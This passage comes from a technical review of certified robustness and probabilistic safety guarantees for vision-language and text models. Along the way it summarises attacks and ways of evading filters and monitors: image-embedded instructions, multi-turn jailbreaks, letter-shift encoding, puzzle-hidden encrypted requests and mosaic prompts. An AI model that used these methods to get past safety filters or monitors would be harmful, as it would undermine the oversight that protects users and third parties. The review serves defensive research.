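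Wang and colleagues tested this on a model that recognises emotions from a video with sound. They kept 5 of 108 video frames and 1,000 of 79,380 audio frames. When an attacker could change 8 video frames and 8 audio frames, over 40% of the clips had a certified correct label. The best earlier method, which draws its samples from one merged pool of frames, certified none. The audio guarantee is slight, though, because 8 audio frames last only about a hundredth as long as one video frame.

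With 10 changed frames of each kind, the certified share fell to zero. This was inevitable with only 100 samples per clip, because certification then requires a lead of about 0.93 and even a unanimous vote proves a lead of only about 0.83. Over 40% of clips stay certified when 10 frames are inserted, and over 60% when 10 are deleted. Wang and colleagues also certified, pixel by pixel, the labels from a model that finds the road using a colour image and a depth image.

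Removing parts of the input works when the evidence is spread out, as an emotion is over many frames, but a meme may be hateful because of one word and one object. Delattre and colleagues applied this kind of sampling to about 100 of their meme pairs, removing text tokens and image patches. LLaVA-Guard flagged 12% of the samples on average when half of the tokens and half of the patches were kept, and 1.8% when 5% of each were kept. Neither setting produced any certificates, nor did keeping the whole image with a fifth of the text, or the whole text with a fifth of the image.

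They report that none of these pairs exceeded the certification threshold once the system removed anything. This cannot be the threshold of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, because an average of 12% requires some pairs to be far above it. They evidently held this method to a stricter standard than the hybrid method.

It would probably have failed under the low threshold as well. If the system keeps half of the tokens, a replaced token appears in half of the samples, so the filter must flag more than half of them for any guarantee to be possible. If the system keeps 5% of the tokens, the filter must flag more than 5% of the samples. The measured averages are well below these limits at every setting. However, some of the hybrid method's advantage comes from an easier task, because its suffix certificates assume the original sentence stays intact. When its noise covers the whole text, its average budget is only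 a third of a token.

### Sound, video and several images

Other combinations of inputs have received less attention. *COMMIT* (2024) certifies the robustness of perception systems that fuse data from several sensors. Its guarantees cover geometric transformations instead of small pixel changes. It finds that current fusion models are more robust than single-sensor models, and that their robustness depends on how they combine the data. It does not cover conversational models.

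A certificate exists for spoken conversation, but it covers sound alone. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models*, add noise to the vectors that a 7-billion-parameter speech model computes from a user's voice. A judge sorts the spoken replies into nine kinds of intent, and the certificate guarantees that the most common kind stays the same. This resembles the judge-based certificates for pictures, except that the nine kinds describe a reply's purpose, not whether it is harmful.

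With σ = 0.25 and 1,000 samples, 47% of decisions have a certified radius of at least 0.5, and no radius can exceed 0.616. These radii apply to the model's internal vectors. The researchers estimate, but have not proven, that the largest radius corresponds to a sound with about 1/20 of the amplitude a listener would notice. The weakest attacks they tried were about twice as large as that sound, so the certificate covers none of them. The paper also reports that noise during training cut successful jailbreaks from 76.2% to 9.1%, but this is a test result for a different version of the model, which runs without smoothing.

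Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, explain why such radii are hard to compare. One can add noise to the sound wave or to a table of frequencies computed from it, and each choice gives a valid certificate for a different set of changes. On environmental sounds, noise on the frequencies certified 68.4% of recordings and noise on the wave 65.5%, but the frequency certificates do not guarantee robustness to a given change in the wave. The certified changes to the wave were small, and for spoken keywords at the highest noise level, the typical radius was about 1/2,000 of the recording's l2 norm. Park and colleagues also cite earlier certificates for speech recognition and speaker recognition.

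Research on video still relies mainly on attacks. *VCR-Bench* (2026), a set of tools for measuring the robustness of video classifiers, includes 30 models, 14 attacks and 10 defences, and reports how often the attacks succeed. Wang and colleagues' emotion recogniser has certificates for video with sound, but it only chooses a label. None of the work described here certifies a vision-language model that answers questions about a video or several images.

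Gaussian smoothing could in principle certify several pictures together, because it can treat any number of them as one long list of pixel values. But all the pictures would then share one radius. If an attacker changes each of 100 video frames by the same amount, a joint radius of 3.76 covers a change of only 0.376 per frame.

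## Which attackers stay inside the certified set?

A certificate covers inputs near some starting input, so it only helps against attackers who have a reason to stay nearby. People who attack image classifiers always had one, because they need a picture that still shows a panda but gets the label "gibbon". If they swap the panda for a real gibbon, the new label is correct and the classifier hasn't been fooled. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, make the same point about the model: its output should change when a noticeable change alters what the picture means. Limiting attackers to small changes was a simple way to keep the true label fixed.

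An attacker who wants a chatbot to explain how to rob a bank has no true label to preserve. The picture only has to get the model to answer, so it can be an altered panda, a square of coloured static or a page of writing. It need not resemble any picture that the model handles safely.

### Malicious users and third parties

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) distinguish two kinds of attacker in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*. A malicious user wants the model to produce something that its developer trained it to refuse. This user writes the prompt, chooses the picture and reads the answer, so there is nobody to hide the attack from. A malicious third party wants to influence what the model does for somebody else. An honest user, or an AI agent working for one, gives the model a picture or an email that the third party has prepared, so the attack may have to look innocent.

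Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, showed that a third party could make changes to pictures, too small to see, that led a model to write captions that could send honest users to malicious websites or spread false information. *Image Hijacks* (2023) used altered pictures to control a model's output while it was running, and warns that such pictures could spread malware or steal private data. Jain and colleagues describe later work in which an altered picture made a model use tools the user had not asked for, such as a calendar. In another study, a single picture jailbroke a large population of agents.

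Local certificates suit the third-party case well. There is an original picture with a right answer, and the attacker often has a reason to change the picture only slightly. The attacker also doesn't write the prompt. This matches the certificates of Seferis and colleagues, in which the text stays fixed while the picture changes.

Neither condition holds for a malicious user. If a model provably refuses to explain how to rob a bank when shown any picture within some distance of a panda photograph, the user can still attach a different photograph or reword the request. Yet Seferis and colleagues consider the most important case to be one that involves this kind of attacker, where a refusal has to survive changes to the picture.

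People who try to get forbidden content past a filter are somewhere in between. Mangal and colleagues mention advertisements that an ad-blocker mistakes for neutral content. These still have to sell to people, and a hateful meme still has to make sense to its readers, so whoever makes them must preserve the meaning but not the pixel values. Mirroring or cropping a picture usually preserves its meaning but moves it far outside any certified radius.

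### What a certificate on the received picture tells the operator

A deployed system certifies the picture it receives, and the certificate also covers the original if a third party changed it by less than the certified radius. Mangal and colleagues use this as the basis for a rule that a system should answer only when it can certify a radius of ε, the most that attackers can change a picture. No attacker can then have changed a label that the system returns.

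The rule depends on the limit ε, and the operator cannot observe how far a picture has moved. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a system can certify an attacked picture just as it certifies a clean one. Suppose σ is 0.5 and a smoothed model labels 90% of the noisy copies of a picture correctly. In the worst case, an attack of l2 size 1.80 can make the model give 99% of the noisy copies the same wrong label. The system would then issue a certificate with a radius of 1.16 for that label. The certificate would be valid, because the original picture is 1.80 away, outside that radius, but the operator would see only a confident vote and a fairly large radius.

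A missing certificate is also hard to interpret. Cullen and colleagues consider it the only reliable signal an operator can act on. Mangal and colleagues note that a failed check guarantees nothing, and that attackers can cause failures on purpose to make the system less useful. If the operator rejects every uncertified picture, a third party can block someone else's picture by pushing it close to a decision boundary.

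Cullen and colleagues also advise operators to show certificates only to people they trust. An attacker who sees a certificate knows where searching is pointless and can concentrate on larger changes.

Before deployment, an operator can estimate a lower limit on a classifier's average accuracy under attack. Suppose the classifier gives the correct label to 60% of ordinary pictures and has a certificate of radius ε for each of these labels. Mangal and colleagues prove that its accuracy on ordinary pictures then cannot fall below 60% on average, whatever attackers do within ε. They assume that pictures with different true labels are at least 2ε apart, and that changes within ε never alter the true label. The limit is useful against third parties because they often alter ordinary pictures, which a test set can represent, but no test set represents the pictures that a malicious user might invent.

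### Certified radii and attack budgets

Checking whether an attack fits inside a certified set requires expressing both in the same units. For a 224 × 224 colour image with values scaled from 0 to 1, changing every value by 1/255 produces a perturbation with an l2 norm of about 1.52. The table compares certified radii with attacks that change every value by their full budget.

| Certificate or attack | Levels per value | l2 size |
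|---|---|---|
| Largest radius possible for Seferis and colleagues | 1.05 | 1.60 |
| Average picture radius for the filter of Delattre and colleagues | 2.6 | 3.99 |
| Attack by Schlarmann and Hein, smaller budget | 1 | 1.52 |
| Attack by Schlarmann and Hein, larger budget | 4 | 6.09 |
| Attack by Qi and colleagues, smallest budget | 16 | 24.3 |
| Attack by Qi and colleagues, middle budget | 32 | 48.7 |
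| Attack by Qi and colleagues, largest limited budget | 64 | 97.4 |

The survey *Safety of Multimodal Large Language Models on Images and Texts* (2024) lists both attack budgets for Schlarmann and Hein. The smaller budget barely fits inside a radius of 1.60, but the larger one does not. With σ at 0.5 and 10,000 noisy copies, the radius reaches the 1.52 needed to cover the smaller budget only if at most two copies get a different label.

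Seferis and colleagues aim to defend against Qi and colleagues' image attack, but even the weakest version of that attack has an l2 size about 15 times the largest possible certified radius. The smoothed system may well resist the attack in practice, but a certificate around the original image cannot guarantee this.

Other measurements suggest that small radii do cover some real attacks. Carlini and colleagues altered pictures until a model began its reply with a toxic phrase, then measured the l2 size of the change. The attack succeeded every time, with an average change of 0.86 for LLaVA, 2.51 and 2.71 for two versions of MiniGPT-4, and 3.91 for LLaMA Adapter. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, a radius of 1.60 would cover the average attack on LLaVA. The starting pictures were random noise, though, so the figures may differ for photographs.

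A malicious user has no reason to stop at the smallest change that works. When Qi and colleagues attacked MiniGPT-4, the average rate of harmful output rose from 36% with an ordinary picture to 63% with changes of up to 16 levels. It was 76% with up to 32 levels, 74% with up to 64, and 79% with no limit. Even a certificate covering 16 levels, which is far beyond current methods, would leave this attacker free to use larger, more effective changes.

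Third parties don't always need small changes either. *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (2023) placed no limit on the size of its changes. In several cases, the changes affected only an unimportant part of the picture and looked like an image-processing error. According to the 2024 survey, the attacks in *Image Hijacks* also worked when confined to a patch. A patch of 40 × 40 pixels covers about 3% of the picture, but changing every value in it by half the brightness range produces a change with an l2 size of about 35.

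### Attacks that make safe pictures look unsafe

A third party may also want a safety filter to raise a false alarm. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) describes an attacker who makes invisible changes to harmless pictures and posts them in public places. When an honest user later includes one in a request, the filter labels it unsafe and the user gets no service. The attacker doesn't know what the user will write, so the altered picture has to work with many prompts. The paper assumes the attacker has the filter's weights. Its examples of filters with public weights include LLaVA-Guard, which Delattre and colleagues used for their joint certificates.

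Those joint certificates, like erase-and-check, guarantee only that unsafe inputs stay flagged. Few users would want to make their own harmless input look harmful, but a third party may want to do this to a user's input.

The low detection threshold τ makes the problem worse. The filter of Delattre and colleagues flags an input if more than about one in 22,000 noisy copies look unsafe. If p is the share of noisy copies of a harmless picture that look unsafe, the picture is certain to stay unflagged only within the radius

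$$R_{\text{safe}}=\sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(\tau)-\Phi^{-1}(p)\right).$$

If the system checks 100,000 noisy copies and labels none unsafe, the true unsafe rate p could still be as high as 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ at 99% confidence. That equals the threshold, so the radius is zero. A million copies with no unsafe labels would give a radius of about 0.5 at σ = 1, or a third of a brightness level per value. A majority threshold would protect safe and unsafe verdicts equally, but it would remove the joint certificates for text and image.

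### The 2026 audit of text defences

Malicious users can also leave the certified set through the text. *Breaking the Assumptions*, an audit from August 2026, tested six defences against semantic attacks, which are fluent jailbreaks that work through their meaning. It ran 100 such prompts, collected from more than 40 public sources, on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Including the multi-turn conversations, the audit has 13,800 records.

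Two of the defences were SmoothLLM, which changes random characters and takes a vote, and erase-and-check, which deletes tokens from the end of a prompt and checks what remains. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The last column comes from a separate test of four-turn conversations.

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check | Four turns, with a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
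| Gemma 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 21.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 4 | 11 | 75.7 |
| Phi-4 | 24 | 38 | 20 | 56.1 |
| Granite 4.1 | 56 | 49 | 43 | 59.9 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 34.9 |
| Mean | 13.33 | 15.17 | 13.16 | 42.10 |

On average, neither defence made a clear difference. There were 11 more jailbreaks in 600 attempts with SmoothLLM, which could easily be chance. For erase-and-check, the success rate was 13.16% whether the system erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt.

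The audit had predicted both results from the assumptions behind the guarantees. The theorems remain true, but they don't apply to these prompts. SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes that an attack stops working when a few characters change, but a role-play scenario keeps its meaning when some words are misspelled. Erase-and-check's guarantee assumes a recognisable harmful request followed by extra tokens. In a semantic attack, the disguise and the request are the same text, so deleting the end doesn't uncover a plainer request.

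The largest increase in the single-turn tests was on Phi-4, where SmoothLLM raised the success rate from 24% to 38%. The audit suggests that the random characters make the text less like the requests Phi-4 learned to refuse. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The p-value is about 0.03, and the audit compares 30 pairs of model and defence without correcting for multiple comparisons, so one or two results this extreme would be expected by chance.

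The erase-and-check figures are harder to interpret. A filter in front of a model can block prompts but cannot make the model comply more often, yet DeepSeek-R1's attack success rate rises from 0% to 11%. The audit also reports 283 records in which every shortened prompt was unsafe, and counts 91 of them as jailbreaks that the defence missed. If the filter assigned the "unsafe" labels, Kumar and colleagues' published method would have blocked all 283. Without those 91, the success rate would be about 8%.

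The audit has other limits. Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without a defence, so the defences could show a benefit only on Phi-4 and Granite. The defences failed even though the attackers did not adapt their prompts to them, so the rates may understate what a determined attacker could achieve. One automated judge, Llama Guard 3, labelled the answers, and people checked only a subset. All the prompts were text, so the audit doesn't measure how well certified image defences withstand semantic attacks.

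### Written instructions and long conversations

Images can carry semantic attacks too, because vision-language models can read text in them. Jain and colleagues describe jailbreaks in which an image contains written instructions while the accompanying prompt looks harmless. They observe that safety training is commonly strongest for text, so a model may be more likely to follow the same instruction when it appears in an image.

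Adding text to a picture changes it by a large l2 distance. Turning a single white pixel black changes the picture by √3, or 1.73, which exceeds a certified radius of 1.60. Black lettering that covers 1% of a white picture changes it by about 39. The same lettering would fall within the 1.60 radius only if its pixel values differed from the background by at most about 10 of the 255 levels.

A larger radius would not be the right solution, because adding a sign to a photograph of a street changes the scene, and a user may want the model to read the sign. To be safe, the model has to treat a stranger's writing as part of the scene without obeying it. A limit on pixel changes does not express this rule about how the model uses what it reads.

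The certificates described so far cover a decision about one input, but a user can spread a harmful request over several harmless-looking messages in a conversation. A filter that checks each message separately could correctly label every one harmless, with a valid certificate for each decision. Jain and colleagues report a similar weakness in video, where attackers spread harmful cues over many frames.

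In the audit's four-turn test, 42.10% of the 6,000 conversations ended in a successful jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 had refused all single-turn attacks, but 75.7% of the four-turn attacks on it succeeded, which shows that a model's refusal of single requests is a poor predictor of its behaviour over several turns. A monitor that read the whole conversation after each turn raised an alarm in only 12% of the successful attacks and 15% of the failed ones. The audit has no figures for the same conversations without the monitor, so we can't tell from it how much the monitor helped.

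One could certify a filter's verdict on a whole conversation by treating the conversation as one long prompt. But the filter would first have to flag the conversation as harmful, and this monitor usually failed to.

### The case for certifying anyway

Supporters of certification can accept most of this. Mangal and colleagues call robustness to small changes a minimum requirement, since a model that fails when pixels change imperceptibly is hard to trust in any security-critical role. They also argue that certification ends the contest between attackers and defenders within the certified set, because the proof covers future attacks as well as known ones. The proof holds for as long as the operator keeps the same system.

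They also doubt that anyone could define a better set. No formula describes all the pictures that mean the same thing to a person. Researchers could train a second model to judge similarity, but an attacker might fool both models at once, and a proof that relied on the second model would then fail. Some larger changes, such as rotations, are simple to describe. Researchers can limit the angle of rotation instead of the pixel changes, and then apply methods developed for small distances to the angle.

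Cullen and colleagues agree that a partial guarantee can improve security, but they worry that an operator who hears that a model is "certified" may neglect other safeguards, which could leave the model less secure than one with no certificate. They recommend treating the certificate as one piece of evidence in a larger process that also includes rules, automated screening and human operators. The audit likewise recommends combining a model that refuses reliably with monitoring that considers the whole conversation.

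This combination makes the most sense against third parties. If a certificate covered every invisible change, an attacker would have to alter the picture visibly, and a person or another filter might notice. Current radii are too small to provide that coverage, because they span only one to three brightness levels per value and larger changes can still be invisible. Even a much larger radius would help little against a malicious user, who can send a different picture.

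## Can harmlessness be guaranteed beyond the neighbourhood of one input?

A malicious user can send an input outside the certified neighbourhood, so some researchers seek a guarantee for most inputs drawn from a stated distribution instead of for every nearby input. These inputs can differ from each other by any amount, and the method works on any model that accepts queries. The guarantee limits how often harm occurs but doesn't rule it out.

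### Three thousand random prompts

Suppose a developer draws 3,000 prompts at random from a large collection, runs the model on each, and finds no harmful answer. Let p be the probability that a random prompt from the collection leads to a harmful answer. The chance of seeing no harm in 3,000 draws is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is 0.1%. So the developer can state with 95% confidence that

$$p\ \le\ 1-0.05^{1/3000}\ \approx\ 0.1\%.$$

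This is again the one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit, applied to prompts instead of noisy copies. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided version, which gives 0.12% because half of the 5% error probability is set aside for a lower limit. A single harmful answer would raise the one-sided limit to about 0.16%.

The calculation doesn't depend on the size of the model or the number of prompts in the collection, but it does require independent draws from the distribution that the guarantee covers. If the prompts came from customer-service logs, the 0.1% limit applies to customer-service prompts and not to those on a jailbreak forum. Stricter limits need proportionally more prompts, about 300,000 for a limit of 0.001%.

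The figure also combines variation between prompts with variation between runs of the same prompt. A p of 0.1% could mean that one prompt in 1,000 always produces harm, or that every prompt produces harm once in 1,000 runs.

### Writing down the distribution

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for stating such distributions precisely. A program describes a graph of concepts or questions, selects random parts of it, and turns them into prompts, which can include images. The system then collects and checks the model's answers and computes a confidence interval. Chaudhary and colleagues argue that harmful inputs are bound to exist among so many possible ones, so a practical certificate should measure how common they are.

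Two certificates establish that a model is unsafe. The first concerns driving, the main example for vision-language models, and shows that Qwen-VL gives a safe response at most 10% of the time for scenes with a right turn in the rain. The second, from a separate test, shows with 95% confidence that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under adversarial prompts.

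The language can also express Wang and others' 2025 certificate for conversations. The certificate uses a graph in which each node is a question meant to elicit harm, and edges connect questions with similar meanings. A random path through the graph becomes a conversation, which counts as harmful if any answer in it is harmful. This covers attacks spread over several messages, but the path is random, while a real attacker chooses the next question after reading the last answer.

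*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) models the conversation as a contest with an adversary over k turns. If the guarantees for each turn are simply multiplied together, the overall guarantee weakens quickly, as it does with successive tokens. The paper instead divides the embedding space into regions and certifies safety within regions separately from transitions between them, which gives a tighter bound.

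### Choosing a threshold to meet a target

The methods above measure the risk of a finished system, while conformal risk control adjusts the system until its expected risk meets a target. As *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) explains, one chooses a bounded loss, such as the rate of safety violations, and a threshold that controls it. Held-out examples then show which threshold values keep the loss low enough.

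Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, apply this to a vision-language agent that operates a phone. A second model, the Guardian, gives each proposed tap or swipe a risk score, and the system executes the action only if the score is at most τ. On n calibration actions with known outcomes, the system picks the largest τ for which

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(\tau)+1\right)\le\alpha,$$

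where L_i(τ) is 1 if action i is harmful and would be executed, and 0 otherwise. With 999 calibration actions and a target α of 1%, the threshold may let through at most nine harmful ones. The extra 1 in the formula treats the next action as if it too were harmful and executed. With fewer than 99 calibration actions, no threshold can meet a 1% target.

The guarantee holds on average if the next action is exchangeable with the calibration actions, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The loss it limits is an average over all proposed actions, with blocked ones counted as zero. The guarantee is therefore weaker than Feng and colleagues suggest when they write that a target of 1% keeps harmful actions to 1% of those the agent executes. If the agent executes 200 of 1,000 proposed actions and ten of the 200 are harmful, the loss is 1%, but 5% of the executed actions are harmful.

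The method met its target in the researchers' tests, which included 150 harmful and 150 ordinary phone tasks. The researchers acknowledge that real use breaks exchangeability, because apps and layouts change and successive actions depend on each other, so they reweight the calibration data to match the apps in use and split it by blocks of actions. These adjustments don't account for an attacker who designs what appears on the screen. To defend against such attacks, the system freezes the user's original goal and treats all on-screen text as untrusted, but the conformal guarantee doesn't cover how well these defences work.

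*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) bounds the risk of generated text. The system writes an answer one claim at a time, and a guardrail model checks each claim. If the guardrail flags a claim, the system goes back and writes another. The risk of a finished answer is one minus the guardrail's score for "safe". If this risk averages 1% over 1,000 calibration prompts, the paper's formula gives an upper limit of about 1.9% with 95% confidence.

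The theorem's formula bounds the average risk across prompts, although it reads like a limit for each prompt. A system with no risk on 99% of prompts and certain harm on the rest would satisfy it. The same guardrail is also used both to remove harm and to measure it. If it misses some kind of harm, the system neither removes nor counts it, so a low certified risk may partly reflect how well the system has learned what the guardrail accepts.

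Kang and colleagues also prove that the system samples from the model's own distribution, restricted to answers the guardrail approves, when an optional resampling step is left out. The proof assumes that if the guardrail flags the opening of an answer, it would also flag every continuation. An answer that repeats a slander to refute it could break this assumption.

Whatever the method, a strict target can require many refusals. Let μ be the average loss when the system answers everything. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows that a system with target α must decline at least a share

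$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

of inputs if a single answer can have a loss of 1. For example, a model that gives harmful answers to 10% of prompts must decline at least 9.1% of them to reach a target of 1%, even if its detector is perfect.

Kotte tested tasks such as extracting names and answering factual questions. Although the datasets were not chosen to defeat the system, the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases when the threshold came from one dataset and the inputs from another.

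Another conformal method, *IntroConformal* (2026), applies to vision-language models but controls factual errors instead of harm. It removes claims from an answer so that, on average, at least 83% of the remaining claims are factual. An answer with all its claims removed counts as having no errors.

### Adding up the probabilities of answers

A developer who has the model's weights can avoid sampling answers, because the model computes a probability for every possible next token. In principle, the developer could list every possible answer to a prompt, label each as harmful or harmless, and add up the probabilities of the harmful ones. There are far too many answers to list, so researchers explore only some of them.

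*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) describes a tool that builds a tree of continuations, keeping only the most likely tokens at each step. PCTL, or probabilistic computation tree logic, is a formal language for statements such as "the text eventually becomes biased with probability at most 1%". The tool passes the tree to a program that computes the exact probability of such an event within the tree.

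For the language model Gemma, the three most likely tokens have a combined probability of about 90% on average. If the tool kept exactly 90% at each step, a tree for ten tokens would hold up to 59,049 texts but cover only 35% of the total probability. A result of zero would mean that the covered 35% contains no harm, but a valid upper limit on harm would have to include the other 65%.

Nazeri and colleagues search for harmful answers directly. They compare the model's internal vectors for harmful and harmless answers, then use the difference to steer the search towards harmful ones. The probabilities of the harmful answers they find add up to a proven lower limit on the total probability of a harmful answer, even if the steering works badly. This method can reveal risks that sampling misses, but it can only prove that a model is unsafe, not that it is safe.

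Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, compute lower and upper bounds on the probability of a harmless answer. Suppose the search has found complete harmless answers with a total probability of 60% and harmful ones with a total of 15%. Unfinished answers make up the other 25%, so the true probability of a harmless answer is between 60% and 85%. The algorithm always extends the most likely unfinished answer. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that this settles every answer above a chosen probability in the fewest runs of the model.

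The tests covered five open models, with 300 prompts for each of three tasks. Most of the prompts included adversarial instructions. The table shows the results for toxic text and insecure code. "Risky" means the probability of a violation is provably above 10%, and "safe" means it is provably at most 10%.

| Model | Toxicity: risky | Safe | Undecided | Code: risky | Safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
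| Qwen3-4B | 54 | 142 | 104 | 103 | 54 | 143 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 | 1 | 18 | 117 | 59 | 124 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 | 0 | 38 | 120 | 19 | 161 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 | 74 | 133 | 97 | 57 | 146 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 | 1 | 20 | 155 | 25 | 120 |

Each prompt took about two minutes. On toxicity, the method proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a sampling method did. That comparison overstates the method's advantage, because the sampler also had to give limits that hold with certainty, which it did by adding up the probabilities of the distinct answers it drew. Its budget allowed at least 78 answers per prompt, and with a statistical test, 14 toxic answers among 78 would be enough to show a risk above 10% with 95% confidence.

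The results for single prompts also combine into a guarantee about a distribution. Wadhwa and colleagues count undecided prompts as not risky and conclude with 95% confidence that, for every model, at least 42% of the prompts in their privacy distribution are risky. For toxicity, the figure is at least 14% for Qwen3-4B and at least 83% for Gemma, Qwen2.5 and Llama.

The answers in these tests had at most 16 or 32 tokens, and the number of possible answers grows rapidly with length. The limits also apply only to one sampling setting and depend on the program that labels the answers. Wadhwa and colleagues reply that ordinary benchmarks rely on the same labelling programs and would be just as unreliable if the programs were wrong. The method needs only next-token probabilities, so a developer could apply it to a fixed image-text pair. However, all the tests used text alone.

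### Attackers do not draw at random

Suppose a developer has certified that at most 0.1% of a collection of ten million prompts lead to harmful answers. Up to 10,000 prompts could still produce harm every time, and an attacker needs only one. The attacker can also write a prompt or alter a picture to create an input outside the collection, and the certified percentage would remain correct however harmful the answer was.

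Developers can include known attacks in the distribution, as Chaudhary et al. and Wadhwa et al. do. The certificate then covers someone who picks from those attacks at random, but not someone who searches for the ones that work or invents a new one. Conformal methods have the same weakness, because an input designed to get past the threshold isn't exchangeable with the calibration data.

A proof about a single prompt holds even when an attacker chooses that prompt, but the attacker can send it repeatedly. If each answer has a 10% chance of being harmful, which still counts as "safe" in the table, ten attempts will produce at least one harmful answer 65% of the time.

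Certificates of failure are much more reliable under attack. If at least 24% of prompts from a published distribution make a model reveal private information, an attacker can sample from the same distribution and will need about four attempts or fewer on average to succeed. Distributional certificates are therefore good at showing that a model is unsafe under attack, but a certificate that harm is rare applies mostly to ordinary use.

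### Hiding a request from a filter

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, no efficient filter can catch every harmful prompt under every prompt distribution. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve.

In a small example of such a puzzle, the solver starts with 2 and squares it ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 77. The result is 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can use a shortcut from number theory to get the same result with two squarings. When the number is hundreds of digits long, no known method can find its factors in reasonable time. Without the factors, the squarings have to be done one after another, so extra computers don't help. The person who created the number knows its factors and can use the shortcut.

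The attack hides such a puzzle in ordinary-looking text. A language model that writes innocent prompts uses random numbers to choose its words. The attacker replaces these numbers with a puzzle and an encrypted harmful request whose key is the puzzle's solution. Encrypted text looks random, so the resulting prompt looks like any other innocent prompt. The target model recovers the numbers from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

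According to the theorem, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there are an attacker and a model for which no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the attacker's prompts from innocent ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist and that the filter must let innocent prompts through. Two other versions of the theorem extend the result to any filter that runs in polynomial time, but in those the model has a secret key that helps attackers.

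Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model is contrived, since ordinary models aren't built to look for encrypted requests in word choices. But they argue that flaws in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them, and cite the theft of over 60 million dollars in a 2016 attack on Ethereum contracts. This is a fair warning about models from an untrusted developer, but it isn't evidence that a filter must fail on any particular existing model.

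A second theorem shows that there can be a model whose harmful answers no efficient filter can tell from harmless ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. In the proof, an answer is harmful if it hides a puzzle that would take far longer to solve than the model takes to run. This definition represents harm that is hard to foresee, such as a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain customers. The theorem is less relevant to explicit instructions for a crime, because readers must understand them to use them.

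The theorem about prompts doesn't apply to a filter as powerful as the model. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed that a "Scientist AI", which explains the world but pursues no goals, could guard other systems. They accepted that such a guardrail must be as intelligent as the system it oversees. Ball and colleagues answer that there would then be little reason to use the untrusted system. This is an argument about cost and not part of the theorem, and an operator might decide to pay for both systems.

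Local certificates are compatible with these results. For example, the joint certificate for text and image guarantees that a pair the filter flags will stay flagged after small changes. The filter never flags a prompt that hides its request this way, so that prompt gets no certificate.

### Answers in code

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) start from Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. A filter therefore cannot reliably recognise every program that behaves like a virus. They concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, whose inputs, outputs and memory are limited.

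Their second theorem does cover answers of limited length. Suppose a user can ask the model to encode its answer, and the filter doesn't know the code. Any permitted text, such as a soup recipe, could then encode a forbidden text in some code. If the filter must block forbidden content in every code the user might know, it has to block everything or nothing.

The theorem assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation. It also lets the code depend on the particular texts, whereas a real user would need to choose a code before seeing the answer. A user could still use a simple code in practice, for example by shifting every letter of a request by three places and asking a model with a code interpreter to answer in the same form. A filter that checks both the request and the answer might detect this, but the theorem covers only filters that have no access to the code.

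Glukhov and colleagues also describe mosaic prompts, in which a user uses separate conversations to request the harmless parts of something harmful. Ransomware, for instance, needs functions that find files and encrypt them, and each function has legitimate uses. Even a correct certificate for every answer would not cover what the user builds from those answers.

Glukhov and colleagues note that one way to solve the encoding problem is to allow only outputs from an approved list. The stock refusal described earlier works this way. However, a system becomes less useful as more of its answers come from such a list. They therefore recommend treating misuse as a computer security problem, with access controls and monitoring of users.

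### Rare behaviour that a prompt can bring out

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, ask whether training can make bad behaviour so rare that no prompt brings it out. They describe the model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part, where the bad part has a weight α before anyone enters a prompt. Each sentence typical of the bad part shifts the model's probabilities towards that part. If the two parts differ by at least β per sentence on average, measured by a standard distance between distributions, there is a prompt of

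$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac1\alpha+\ln\frac1\varepsilon+\ln4\right)$$

sentences that brings the model's average behaviour to within ε of the bad part's worst guaranteed level.

The length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, where α is the weight of the bad part. If α is one in a million, β is 5 and ε is 0.01, four sentences are enough. If α is a thousand times smaller, six are enough. The theorem applies to any α above zero.

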